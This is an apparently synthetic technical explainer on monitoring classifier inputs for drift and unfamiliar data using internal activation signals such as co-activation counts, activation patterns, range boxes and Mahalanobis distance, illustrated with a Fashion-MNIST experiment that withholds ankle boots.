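# Monitoring neural network inputs for drift: what aggregate signals reveal and what they cannot say about single predictions

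## What a monitor of inputs can be asked

Drift is a change over time in the distribution of a model's inputs, meaning which kinds arrive and how often. Drift monitoring checks whether the inputs a machine-learning model receives in use still resemble those it was trained on. The model is usually a classifier, a program that assigns each input (a photograph, a card payment, a loan application) one label from a fixed list. Developers train a classifier on labelled examples, measure its accuracy on other labelled examples they held back, and then use it on inputs that nobody has labelled yet. The measured accuracy describes the deployed classifier only as long as the new inputs, and the right answers to them, are like the old ones.

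A classifier keeps running when it receives the wrong inputs. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources, describe such failures as silent because the service stays available and returns valid-looking responses while its predictions get worse. Correct labels would expose the problem, but they arrive late. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the wait at 30 to 180 days in fraud detection, where disputes and chargebacks supply the labels, and at 12 to 36 months in consumer credit. Some labels never arrive. For example, a bank does not find out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

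Any alarm that depends on labels can fail if the labels arrive late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tied an alarm to the measured performance of a simulated mental-health classifier. The alarm went off soon after the decline began when labels were instant, but never went off when they were a month late. The delay lasted 18 of the simulation's 20 steps, so this result was almost inevitable, but an operator in the first month after a change is in much the same position.

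An input monitor uses the input, the output, and the values the network computes in between. These are all available at the moment of prediction, so the monitor can work without labels.

### A classifier for clothes

One experiment serves as an example throughout. In *Node co-activations as a means of error detection*, Myllyaho, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2022) used Fashion-MNIST, a public collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They removed every ankle boot from the training set but left the boots in the test set, which therefore held 1,000 boots and 9,000 pictures from the nine classes used in training. An online shop that sorts its product photographs with such a network would face a similar situation if its suppliers began to send boots.

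A neural network consists of layers of small computing elements called units, also known as nodes or neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum z through an activation function. The result is the unit's activation for that input. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. For example, a unit might have weights 0.5 and −1 and the constant 1. If it receives 2 and 3, the sum is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1 and the output is 0, so the unit is off and contributes nothing to the next layer. If it receives 6 and 3, the sum is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 and the output is 1, so the unit is on.

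The first network that Myllyaho and colleagues trained passes the 784 pixel values of a picture through three layers that scan for local patterns, then through a layer of 64 units and one of 128. It outputs ten scores, one per garment. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and the largest determines the label. The list of 128 activations from the last layer before the scores is an embedding, a compact description of the picture. After training, certain groups of units tend to be on together for certain garments. An internal signal is a score that measures how far the activations for one input depart from these usual combinations, for instance by counting the pairs of units that are on together for that input but seldom were in training.

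### Three questions

Someone who installs a monitor may want to know whether the mix of inputs has changed, whether a particular input is unfamiliar (of a kind absent from the training data), or whether a particular prediction is wrong. The mix is a property of a whole batch, so it can't be judged from a single input. Unfamiliarity depends on how one input compares with the training data. Whether a prediction is wrong depends on the correct label and on the network, since a second network trained on the same data would make different mistakes.

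In the shop, these questions can have different answers. In October it photographs more coats and fewer dresses, so the mix changes even though every garment is familiar. A single boot among ten thousand pictures is unfamiliar but barely changes the mix. The network will also get that boot wrong, because no training picture was labeled "ankle boot"; it may classify it as a sneaker. If the shop sends boots and sneakers to the same footwear page, the mistake does almost no harm.

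A network can label an unfamiliar input correctly when the input shows a known class under new conditions. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested a network that sorts photographs into ten classes of animals and vehicles, raising the brightness of the test pictures in three steps. Its accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. A monitor that rejected every picture at the mildest setting would therefore have discarded mostly correct predictions. The brightness scale also has no natural point at which pictures become unfamiliar, so someone has to choose one.

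The clothing network also makes errors on familiar inputs. Of the 9,000 familiar garments, it labelled 8,265 correctly and 735 incorrectly. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag all 1,000 boots and nothing else. Counting every boot as an error, it would miss 735 of 1,735 wrong predictions, or 42%. Guérin and colleagues tested this idea on real data, using the known origin of each picture in place of a perfect detector. In 18 tests with new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors, and it caught a smaller share when the unfamiliar pictures were altered versions of familiar ones. Such a detector will miss some errors whenever a network errs on familiar inputs, but the share depends on how many unfamiliar inputs a test contains and how good the network is, so neither figure carries over to another system.

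Knowing whether the overall mix of inputs has changed is not enough to judge a single input. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compare a set of recent inputs with a set of older ones, and they state that their method cannot decide whether any given input is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD).

### Kinds of change

If x is an input and y is its correct label, p(x) is the distribution of inputs, and p(y|x) describes which label is correct for a given input. In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. In label shift, the classes change in frequency but each class looks the same as before, as with the coats in October. In concept drift, p(y|x) changes. For example, if the shop decides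 that long shirts now count as dresses, the correct label for the same photograph changes. When a new class arrives, the correct label for some inputs is missing from the classifier's list or its training, as with the boots. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a driving model that has no class for dogs.

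Authors do not agree on these names. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic shift" to mean new classes, but Ferreira and colleagues reserve it for known objects with unusual attributes, such as pedestrians in winter clothes when the detector was trained in summer. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls a change in p(x) virtual drift and a change in p(y|x) real drift. Myllyaho and colleagues use "concept drift" for the boots. Concept drift in the narrow sense above can occur without any drift in the inputs.

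A monitor that works without labels cannot detect a change that leaves the distribution of inputs, p(x), the same. Covariate shift changes p(x) by definition. Label shift normally changes it too, because p(x) is the sum over classes of p(y) × p(x|y), so more coats mean more coat-like pictures. A new class also changes p(x) if its members look different from the old garments. But when the shop redefines "dress", the distribution of photographs stays the same. An internal signal is a fixed function of the photograph, so its distribution also stays the same, including its average and the share of values above any threshold. A larger batch does not help. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves, for models that rank stocks, that if only the relation between input and outcome changes, no aggregate of the scores detects the change better than chance.

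Solozobov checked the same point on 1.37 million loans by altering only the labels, and the readings of four label-free monitors did not change at all in any period. This result was guaranteed because none of the monitors uses labels, and the paper presents the test as a structural verification. In practice, inputs and labels may well change together. A recession alters both who applies for loans and who repays them, and a monitor may detect the change in applicants. But the lender still cannot tell from the monitor how much of the overall change is in repayment.

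Conversely, a large change in p(x) may be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues remark that distributions shift constantly in practice, often benignly. Determining whether accuracy has fallen requires labels or further assumptions.

### Scores, flags and counts

An internal signal gives each input a score. To act on single inputs, an operator picks a threshold and flags every input that scores above it. Suppose the shop runs such a detector over the 10,000 test pictures and gets the following counts. The row totals come from the experiment, and the other counts are invented for illustration.

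| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle boots (unfamiliar) | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Other garments (familiar) | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| All pictures | 1,050 | 8,950 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector flags, 600 of 1,000, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of familiar inputs that it flags, 450 of 9,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are unfamiliar, 600 of 1,050, or 57%. The flag rate is the share of all inputs that are flagged, 10.5%. It is the only one of the four that the shop can compute without knowing which pictures show boots.

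A lower threshold flags more boots but also more coats. To compare signals without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, the AUROC. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen boot scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar garment. A signal that ranks every boot above every familiar garment has an AUROC of 1, and one that ranks them at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

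Precision depends on how common boots are, unlike the AUROC and the two rates. If 100 of 10,000 pictures show boots, the same detector flags 60 boots and 495 familiar garments, and precision drops to 11%.

These all measure how well the detector recognizes unfamiliar inputs. The table's second row includes the 735 misclassified garments along with the other garments, so flagging a misclassified garment counts as a false positive, even though the flag would be useful to a shop worried about wrong labels.

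### Why look inside the network

Comparing the raw pictures instead is difficult for two reasons. Even a small grey picture holds 784 numbers and a small colour one 3,072, and photographing a coat a few pixels further to the left changes many of them without producing a different kind of picture. Rabanser and colleagues also point out that statistical tests comparing two sets of data lose power as the number of dimensions grows.

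The outputs, by contrast, can leave out too much information. A label identifies only one of ten classes. The softmax values carry more information, but they record only the differences between the final scores, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce the same softmax values as scores of 12, 11 and 10. If boots produced low scores for every garment and coats produced high ones, the softmax values might not show it. For reasons like these, Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto (2022), in *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks*, argue for monitoring an intermediate layer, where the network has already removed much irrelevant detail but has not yet reduced the input to a label.

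Their results support the argument only weakly. They gave a ten-class image classifier pictures from new classes (kangaroos, butterflies, trains and rockets) and compared a monitor on its 16-number embedding with monitors on its softmax output. With the largest set of reference pictures, the embedding monitor flagged 79% of the new-class pictures and 31% of the familiar test pictures, while the better-known of the two softmax monitors flagged 79% and 33%. With half as many reference pictures, the embedding monitor flagged 91% and 47%, and the softmax monitor 92% and 57%. The embedding monitor therefore raised somewhat fewer false alarms but was no better at detecting new classes. Both monitors raised false alarms far more often than the 5% rate the authors had set the threshold to give.

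The case for monitoring outputs is even stronger when the question is whether the mix of inputs has changed. Rabanser and colleagues compared methods for detecting a shift between two sets of images, and statistical tests on the outputs of an already trained classifier did best. A team that builds an internal signal would do well to run a softmax monitor beside it, which takes almost no extra compute, and to keep the internal signal only if it adds something.

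The inner layers discard information too. A network learns features that separate its training classes and need not keep other information. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and their embeddings overlapped heavily. A standard distance score on those embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The network computes its final scores from the same embedding, so a monitor on the outputs could not have recovered the distinction either.

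## Choosing and computing an internal signal

Every internal signal relies on a summary of the network's normal behaviour. To make one, developers run the training inputs through the trained network and summarise which units respond and how strongly. In use, the monitor compares each new input's activations with this summary and returns a score. The network already computes the activations to make its prediction, so the monitor adds only the comparison. Signals differ mainly in the summary they use, and information left out of the summary cannot affect the score.

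### Rare co-activations

Myllyaho and colleagues summarise the training run as a table of pairs. For two units n and m, the co-activation rate is

rate(n, m) = (training inputs on which n and m are both active) ÷ (training inputs on which n is active)

This rate estimates how likely m is to be on when n is on, so the order matters. Suppose n is active on 20 training pictures, m is active on 400, and both are active on 4. Then rate(n, m) is 4/20 = 20%, but rate(m, n) is 4/400 = 1%. If "rare" means a rate below 5%, a new picture that turns on both units adds one rare co-activation to its count, because only the ordered pair (m, n) is rare.

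The example also shows a weakness in the definition. Even if n never fired without m, rate(m, n) could not exceed 20/400 = 5%. In a training set of 10,000 pictures, two unrelated units with these frequencies would fire together 0.8 times on average, so four coincidences mean that n and m fire together about five times as often as chance would predict. The pair is rare only because n rarely fires. One rarely used unit that fires alongside 3,000 ordinary ones can therefore add up to 3,000 to a single picture's count. Myllyaho and colleagues suggest that pairs rare in both directions may be more informative, but they did not test this.

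Their first algorithm builds the table one training input at a time. For each active unit n, it adds one to cell (n, m) for every active unit m, including n itself, so cell (n, n) counts the inputs on which n was active. The algorithm then divides each row by its diagonal cell. Taken literally, the published pseudocode divides cell (n, n) by itself partway through the row, which turns it into 1 and leaves all later cells in the row as raw counts. Saving the diagonal value first avoids this. A unit that was never active in training also needs a separate rule, because its row would be 0 divided by 0.

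The second algorithm scores new inputs. For every ordered pair of units that are active on the input, it looks up the rate. It keeps three counters, with thresholds of 5%, 1% and 0.1%, and adds one to each counter whose threshold is above that rate. The authors used several thresholds because they did not know in advance how rare a pair has to be in a given network. Small networks use each unit for more tasks and have few pairs that are rarely active together. In one of their networks, which had 192 hidden units, no picture had more than one rare co-activation when any positive output counted as active, while pictures in the larger clothing network averaged tens of thousands.

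They also had to decide when a unit counts as active. With a threshold of zero, any positive output qualifies, but an output of 0.001 hardly affects the next layer. They therefore repeated the procedure with thresholds that discard the weakest 1% and the weakest 10% of positive activations (0.0156 and 0.112 in the clothing network). In the layers that scan for local patterns, they used the values after pooling, which keeps only the strongest activation in each two-by-two block of positions, because only those values reach the next layer.

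The lowest rarity threshold needs a lot of data. If a unit was on for 1,000 training pictures or fewer, a single co-occurrence gives a rate of at least 0.1%, so only pairs that never occurred together can fall below the threshold.

The table also grows with the square of the number of units. The layer sizes of the clothing network imply 14 × 14 × 32 = 6,272 units after the first pooling step, 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 after the second and 3 × 3 × 128 = 1,152 after the third. The remaining layers have 64, 128 and 10 units, which brings the total to 10,762. The table therefore holds rates for about 116 million ordered pairs and takes up about 460 megabytes at four bytes per rate. The time to build it is proportional to the number of inputs times the square of the number of units, which in the worst case means about 6 trillion steps for the 54,000 training pictures that remain when the boots are excluded.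 These steps can be done as one large matrix multiplication, so building the table is feasible for a network of this size. A network with ten times as many units would need a table of more than 11 billion rates.

About 98% of the units are in the pooled layers, and more than half are in the first of these layers. Each of these units responds to one local pattern at one position, so shifting a coat slightly activates a different set of units. A count over all layers therefore depends heavily on where small patterns lie in the picture. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) avoid individual positions for this reason in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. For each local pattern, they record the share of positions at which it is active and its lowest and highest values. In the clothing network, this would reduce the three pooled layers to 672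 numbers, and they would add the 128 from the last hidden layer.

### Stored on/off patterns

*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that records the whole combination of active units in a layer close to the output, rather than splitting it into pairs as a pair count does. The monitor writes the layer's state as a string of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each active unit. For each class, it stores the strings produced by correctly classified training images of that class. When the network assigns a new input to class c, the monitor flags the input if its string is not among those stored for c.

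Exact matching is too strict because a layer of 40 units has about a trillion possible strings, and familiar inputs often produce new ones. Cheng and colleagues therefore enlarge each set by adding every string that differs from a stored one in at most γ digits (a Hamming distance of at most γ). If a set holds only 001, then γ = 1 adds 101, 011 and 000. With 21 units and γ = 3, each stored string adds 1,561 neighbours.

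The monitor stores these large sets as binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes-or-no questions about the digits. Checking a string takes time at most proportional to the number of units, but the diagrams become unwieldy beyond about 200 units. For larger layers, the monitor covers only the units with the most influence on the class score. In the last hidden layer, that influence is the size of the weight connecting the unit to the class. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a later alternative that keeps the strings in a plain table on a graphics processor and compares a new string with all of them at once.

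The 2018 experiments used two networks. One classifies handwritten digits, and its monitor covered all ten classes and a layer of 40 units. The other classifies 43 kinds of German traffic sign, and its monitor covered only the stop-sign class and 21 of the 84 units in a layer. All test images came from familiar classes, so the results measure how often a flag coincides with a misclassification.

| Monitor | γ | Share of images flagged | Share of flagged images misclassified |
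|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| Digits | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| Digits | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| Stop signs | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| Stop signs | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% |
| Stop signs | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| Stop signs | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

Raising γ makes flags rarer and more often right, but the monitor also misses more mistakes. The digit percentages are consistent with a test set of 10,000 images, of which the monitor flagged 766, 201 and 60 as γ rose from 0 to 2. Of those flagged images, 82, 44 and 19 were misclassified. The network misclassified 119 images (1.19%) in total, so the monitor caught 69% of its mistakes at γ = 0 and 16% at γ = 2.

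The trade-off looks much better for stop signs, but it rests on very few images. The smallest whole numbers that fit the percentages are 240 images, with 79, 36, 17 and 11 flags as γ rises from 0 to 3, of which 8, 7, 7 and 6 fell on misclassified images. Going from γ = 0 to γ = 3 would then have removed 66 of 71 mistaken flags while losing two of eight correct ones. If the counts really are that small, 54.54% is six images out of eleven, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 23% to 83%, which is too imprecise for choosing γ for another network.

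The traffic-sign network was 99.98% accurate on its training images, and the monitor accepts every correctly classified training image by construction. At γ = 0, however, a third of the fresh stop-sign images produced a string that the monitor had not stored. A team that sets a threshold on the training data will get far more false positives than it expects, so it needs a separate set of familiar inputs that neither the network nor the monitor has used.

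An on/off string records which units fire together but not how strongly, so outputs of 0.01 and 10 both become a 1. The pair count also omits strength, so an input that activates the usual units at ten times their usual strength gets a normal score from both signals.

### Ranges and Gaussian models

A monitor can take activation strength into account by storing, for each unit i, the lowest value mᵢ and the highest value Mᵢ that the training inputs produced. It flags a new input if any unit falls outside the range from mᵢ − δ to Mᵢ + δ, where δ is a small safety margin. Together, the ranges form a box in the space of activations that contains the activations of every training input. Storing the box takes two numbers per unit, and checking an input against it takes two comparisons per unit.

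The box may also contain a lot of empty space. One unusual training image can permanently widen a range, and there may be no training inputs near the corners. Developers reduce the empty space by making a separate box for each class, or by splitting a class into clusters of similar inputs and drawing a box around each cluster. A plain box monitor also gives only a yes-or-no result. Yahiaoui and colleagues instead compute a graded score by counting how many values lie outside the best-fitting box of the predicted class.

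Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, use the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the training values for each class and unit, instead of the extremes. They accept values between μ − kσ and μ + kσ. If the values follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, k = 2 accepts about 95% of them. The monitor flags an input if too few units have values within their ranges. It allows some units to be out of range because requiring all of them to be within range would reject nearly every input. With 128 independent units, each within its range 95% of the time, all of them would be within range for only 0.14% of familiar inputs.

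The authors set their threshold so that false alarms were about as common as with a box monitor. In most tests, their method detected about as many unfamiliar images as the box monitor or more, and it detected clearly more on a set of small colour photographs. Their histograms show that only some units follow the bell shape closely. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan advise against relying on that shape and recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. It guarantees only that at least 75% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean, and 89% within three, so a developer who wants guaranteed coverage has to accept wider ranges.

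Models that treat each unit separately do not capture how units vary together. Suppose that, for coats, two units each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before the ReLU, where values can be negative, and that their correlation is 0.9. Values of 1.5 and 1.5 would be quite ordinary, but 1.5 and −1.5 would hardly ever occur together. Separate checks on the two units would still accept the second pair, because each value lies within two standard deviations of the mean.

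### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance takes these correlations into account. Let h(x) be the embedding of input x, usually the activations of the last hidden layer. From the training data, the developer computes the mean embedding μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. Σ is the average of (h(x) − μ_c)(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ over all training inputs, with c as the class of x. The squared distance of a new input from class c is

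d_c(x) = (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

and the signal is the smallest of these values over all classes. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to departures in directions in which the training embeddings vary little. In the example with two units, the values 1.5 and 1.5 give d = 2.4, while 1.5 and −1.5 give d = 45.

The formula assumes that each class is a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examines what happens when neither assumption holds. It compares two image classifiers trained on the same large collection of photographs, with thresholds set so that 95% of familiar images passed. Among unfamiliar images, 31.3% also passed with one network and 58.2% with the other, although the second was the better classifier (87.1% accuracy against 84.5%). The paper attributes the difference largely to the length of the embedding, ‖h(x)‖.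 In the second network, length varied far more within and between classes than the Gaussian model allows, and inputs with short embeddings received low scores whether they were familiar or not. This also explains a known failure on black or single-colour pictures, which activate few units and therefore have short embeddings and can receive low scores.

The remedy is to divide every embedding by its length before computing the means and the covariance. Müller and Hein found that this consistently improved detection across 44 classifiers and five sets of unfamiliar images. However, it again removes overall strength from the signal, because the normalised embedding stays the same if every activation becomes ten times larger.

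A developer can avoid assuming any shape for the training embeddings by storing them all and using the distance from a new input's embedding to its nearest stored neighbours. Yahiaoui and colleagues point out that this method captures fine structure well, but that the stored data grow with the training set and need an index for fast search.

### Which layer to read

Most monitors read a layer near the output, and simple experiments support that choice. Hashemi and colleagues trained a network on only some digits and applied the Gaussian vote to one layer at a time. The vote detected 44.6% of the unfamiliar digits in the fifth layer, 69.2% in the sixth, 73.0% in the seventh and 73.5% in the eighth, the last before the output. Using all four layers together raised detection to 80.0%, but the share of flags that fell on familiar digits also rose, from 6.4% with the eighth layer alone to 9.8%.

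The best layer depends on the kind of change, however. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that, for a common image classifier under covariate shift, always picking the best hidden layer would clearly improve detection over the final scores. Early layers, which respond to edges and colours, looked like good candidates. The reported gain is an upper limit because it assumes the layer is picked after seeing the answers, and the paper leaves open how to pick it beforehand. Some layers separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs well but in reverse, giving unfamiliar inputs the values that normally indicate familiar ones, so a fixed threshold on those layers would flag the wrong inputs.

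*Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) tested classifiers on classes they had not been specifically trained on and found that single inner layers gave marginal and inconsistent gains over the final layer. The two papers are compatible if inner layers help mainly when the look of the images changes, as with darkness or blur. A team that expects such changes has some reason to monitor an early layer as well.

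Developers must also choose whether to read a unit before or after its activation function, and this can matter more than the choice of layer. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, split the training activations of each class into clusters and applied the Gaussian vote to each cluster. They set thresholds to flag 10% of the correctly classified familiar images. On a network for small colour photographs, the monitor caught 21.7% of the misclassified familiar images when it read the last hidden layer's values before the ReLU, and 1.6% when it read them after the ReLU. Flagging images at random at the same rate would catch about 10%. The ReLU removes much of the variation that the Gaussian model describes and leaves values that are far from bell-shaped.

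Without clusters, the vote before the ReLU caught only 5.2% of the mistakes. The Mahalanobis distance worked better without clusters than with them, catching 24.2% of the mistakes compared with 16.2% with three clusters per class, probably because it already accounts for correlations and each cluster has less data from which to estimate them. Across the eleven groups of errors in the test, the Mahalanobis distance without clusters did better on six and the clustered vote on five. Neither caught many mistakes, and a monitor that flags one correct prediction in ten while finding less than a quarter of the mistakes is of little use for stopping individual errors.

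### Harmless perturbations

A signal that rises whenever the light changes slightly will raise many flags even when there is no drift that matters. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) describes installing activation monitors in a model vehicle on a laboratory race track, where small changes in daylight triggered warnings. He considered a false positive rate of about 1% unacceptable for driving.

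His solution widens the stored summary around every training input. He assumes that each input value, or each value in some early layer, may vary by up to Δ, and he calculates the lowest and highest value that each monitored unit can then reach. A box monitor stores these wider ranges. An on/off monitor stores a wildcard, which matches both on and off, for any unit whose value could fall on either side of its threshold. For example, a unit with weights 0.5 and −1 and the constant 1 is on for the inputs 6 and 3, where its sum is 1. If both inputs may vary by 1, the sum can lie anywhere between −0.5 and 2.5, so the monitor stores a wildcard. An input can never trigger a warning if all its values are within Δ of the same training input's values.

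In the laboratory, this lowered the false positive rate from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. At ten pictures a second, which Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan use as a realistic rate for a driving system, a false warning would occur every 80 seconds instead of every 16. Cheng also found monitors that had no false positives but rarely warned when they should have. He describes the evaluation as preliminary, and it covers one track.

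The margin Δ allows for small independent changes to the input values, but not for a coat that has shifted by a few pixels in an image. Summaries over all positions, such as those of Yahiaoui and colleagues, handle such shifts better. The Gaussian vote tolerates some change because a few units can leave their ranges without changing the result. A small change can have a large effect on the Mahalanobis distance if it moves the embedding in a direction in which the training embeddings hardly varied.

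### Memory and data

The following figures are for the clothing network, which was trained on 54,000 pictures in nine classes. All signals except the pair count use only the 128 units of the last hidden layer.

| Signal | Stored summary | Size | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare co-activations, all layers | One rate per ordered pair | 116 million numbers | Strength, combinations of three or more units |
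| On/off patterns | One string per correctly classified picture | At most 54,000 strings, 0.9 megabytes | Strength, earlier layers |
| Boxes, one per class | Lowest and highest value per unit | 2,304 numbers | Correlation, earlier layers |
| Gaussian vote | Mean and standard deviation per class and unit | 2,304 numbers | Correlation, earlier layers |
| Mahalanobis distance | Nine means, one covariance matrix | 17,536 numbers | Differences in shape between classes, earlier layers |
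| Nearest neighbours | All training embeddings | 6.9 million numbers | Earlier layers |

The pair count is large mostly because of the early layers. A table restricted to the 128 units of the last hidden layer would need only 16,384 rates. Myllyaho and colleagues leave comparing early and late layers to future work, so their results don't show whether the smaller table would work as well.

Running time follows a similar order. A box or a Gaussian vote takes a few hundred comparisons per picture. The Mahalanobis distance takes about 17,500 multiplications if the developer transforms the embedding once and then measures ordinary distances to the class means. The pair count looks up every ordered pair of active units, so a picture that activates 3,000 units requires 9 million lookups. That is no obstacle for a shop that sorts its photographs overnight, but it could be for a car that has to react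 within a tenth of a second.

Ranges and means need the least data, although a range keeps growing as new pictures bring new extremes. A covariance matrix for 128 units contains 8,256 distinct values, and it has no inverse unless there are more training pictures than units. It also has no inverse if some unit is always zero, so the developer must drop such units or add a small constant to the diagonal. Sharing one matrix among the classes helps those with too few pictures to estimate their own.

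Developers also differ on which training inputs should define normal behaviour. Cheng and colleagues use only those that the network classified correctly. Myllyaho and colleagues used all of them and suspect that this may have weakened their signal, because combinations of units that lead to mistakes are then counted as normal. If the network is accurate, leaving out the misclassified inputs removes few examples.

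### What speaks for each signal

Among recent comparisons, *MahaVar* (2026) most clearly compares embedding distances with scores that use only the network's outputs. On six sets of unfamiliar images, the plain Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.669, compared with 0.787 for the largest softmax value. Dividing the embeddings by their length, which takes one line of code, raised the distance's average to 0.828, but its advantage over the softmax value varied between image sets. On images of textures, the normalised distance reached 0.868 and the softmax value 0.781. On photographs from CIFAR-10, which the benchmark counts as close to the familiar classes, the softmax value was slightly ahead, at 0.785 against 0.770.

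In *Monitizer*, Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) present a tool that runs 19 monitors on a given network and compares them on different kinds of unfamiliar input. They conclude that no monitor does best on every kind. For a digit network, one version of the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 1.00 on digits with inverted colours but 0.49, no better than chance, on digits with higher contrast.

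The ranking of the monitors in that experiment may be wrong. Two of them, the largest final score and the "energy" (a smoothed version of that maximum), normally order inputs almost identically, and in *MahaVar* their average AUROCs are 0.8025 and 0.8026. In the digit experiment, however, their AUROCs add up to exactly 1 on each of the five kinds of change that the paper highlights, for example 0.82 and 0.18 on images of Japanese characters. The most likely explanation is that one of the scores had its sign reversed. The Gaussian vote and the nearest-neighbour distance both scored 0 on inverted digits and may have had the same problem. A team that gets an AUROC far below 0.5 in its own tests should check the sign before rejecting the signal.

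The normalised Mahalanobis distance on the last hidden layer is the most defensible starting point for a new monitor on an image classifier. It accounts for correlation, needs little memory, and has the broadest recent evidence, from 44 networks. It will miss whatever the network has discarded by that layer, such as the difference between dogs and cats in Li and colleagues' experiment.

The Gaussian vote and the box suit devices with very little memory or time. The vote handles unusual training images better, but both methods ignore correlation and need clusters to compensate. A box or a set of stored patterns is better where a safety case requires a definite statement about each flag. When such a monitor flags an input, the input's activations certainly lie outside everything recorded in training, whatever the distribution, but the prediction may still be correct.

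The argument for counting rare co-activations is more limited. The count covers all layers without assuming any distribution, and its average was about three times as high for boots as for familiar garments. But it requires the most computation of these signals, it depends on where an object is in the picture, and a single rarely used unit can inflate it. *MahaVar*, Azeem and colleagues, and the 2024 tests by Hashemi and colleagues did not include it, so there is no evidence that it does better than a signal that requires less computation.

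A team can make that comparison on its own data using the method of the boots experiment. It trains a copy of the network without one class, then computes each candidate signal on held-out pictures of that class and of the others. It repeats this with several classes, because boots may be much easier to detect as a new class than shirts. If the team also expects changes in lighting or cameras, it should add pictures altered in those ways, since a signal that detects new classes may not respond to darker pictures.

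## Reading the share of unfamiliar inputs from the average signal

To estimate how many unfamiliar inputs have arrived when the average signal rises, an operator needs to know the gap between the signal's average on familiar inputs and its average on unfamiliar ones. The boots experiment measured both averages for the count of rare co-activations, which are pairs of units that are active together on an input but rarely were in training.

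### The co-activation experiment

Myllyaho and colleagues trained four networks on Fashion-MNIST, withholding one class from each, and then ran the full test set through every network: 9,000 pictures from familiar classes and 1,000 from the withheld one. They took the idea of withholding a class from *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2020), which used it with handwritten digits.

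Three of the networks are convolutional, so their early layers scan the picture for local patterns. The main one has an output for ankle boots but was trained without them, as if its developer expected boots but had no pictures of them. A copy has only nine outputs, as if the developer did not know that boots existed. The third convolutional network was trained with boots but without shirts. The fourth network is small and fully connected, with hidden layers of 64 and 128 units, and was also trained without boots. Each network went through the training data 15 times. The networks were deliberately not trained to the best possible accuracy, because a nearly perfect network would have made too few mistakes to analyse.

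The averages below use the loosest settings, which count a unit as active if its output is positive and a pair as rare if its rate is below 5%.

| Network | Class withheld | Accuracy on familiar pictures | Average count, correct | Average count, incorrect | Average count, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ten outputs | Ankle boot | 91.8% | 39,026 | 40,490 | 115,803 |
| Convolutional, nine outputs | Ankle boot | 91.7% | 26,221 | 28,799 | 77,398 |
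| Convolutional, ten outputs | Shirt | 95.6% | 38,167 | 33,424 | 42,831 |
| Small, fully connected | Ankle boot | 88.4% | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.042 |

In the main network, the 9,000 familiar pictures averaged 39,146 rare co-activations, and the boots averaged about three times as many. The medians were further apart, at 9,380 for correctly classified pictures, 13,811 for incorrectly classified ones and 85,318 for boots. The familiar average is more than four times the familiar median because a minority of pictures have very high counts. The highest count in the test, 739,477, came from a picture the network classified correctly. The highest for a misclassified picture was 688,498, and no boot exceeded 494,998. The groups separate better at the low end, where some familiar pictures had only a handful of rare co-activations but no boot had fewer than 524.

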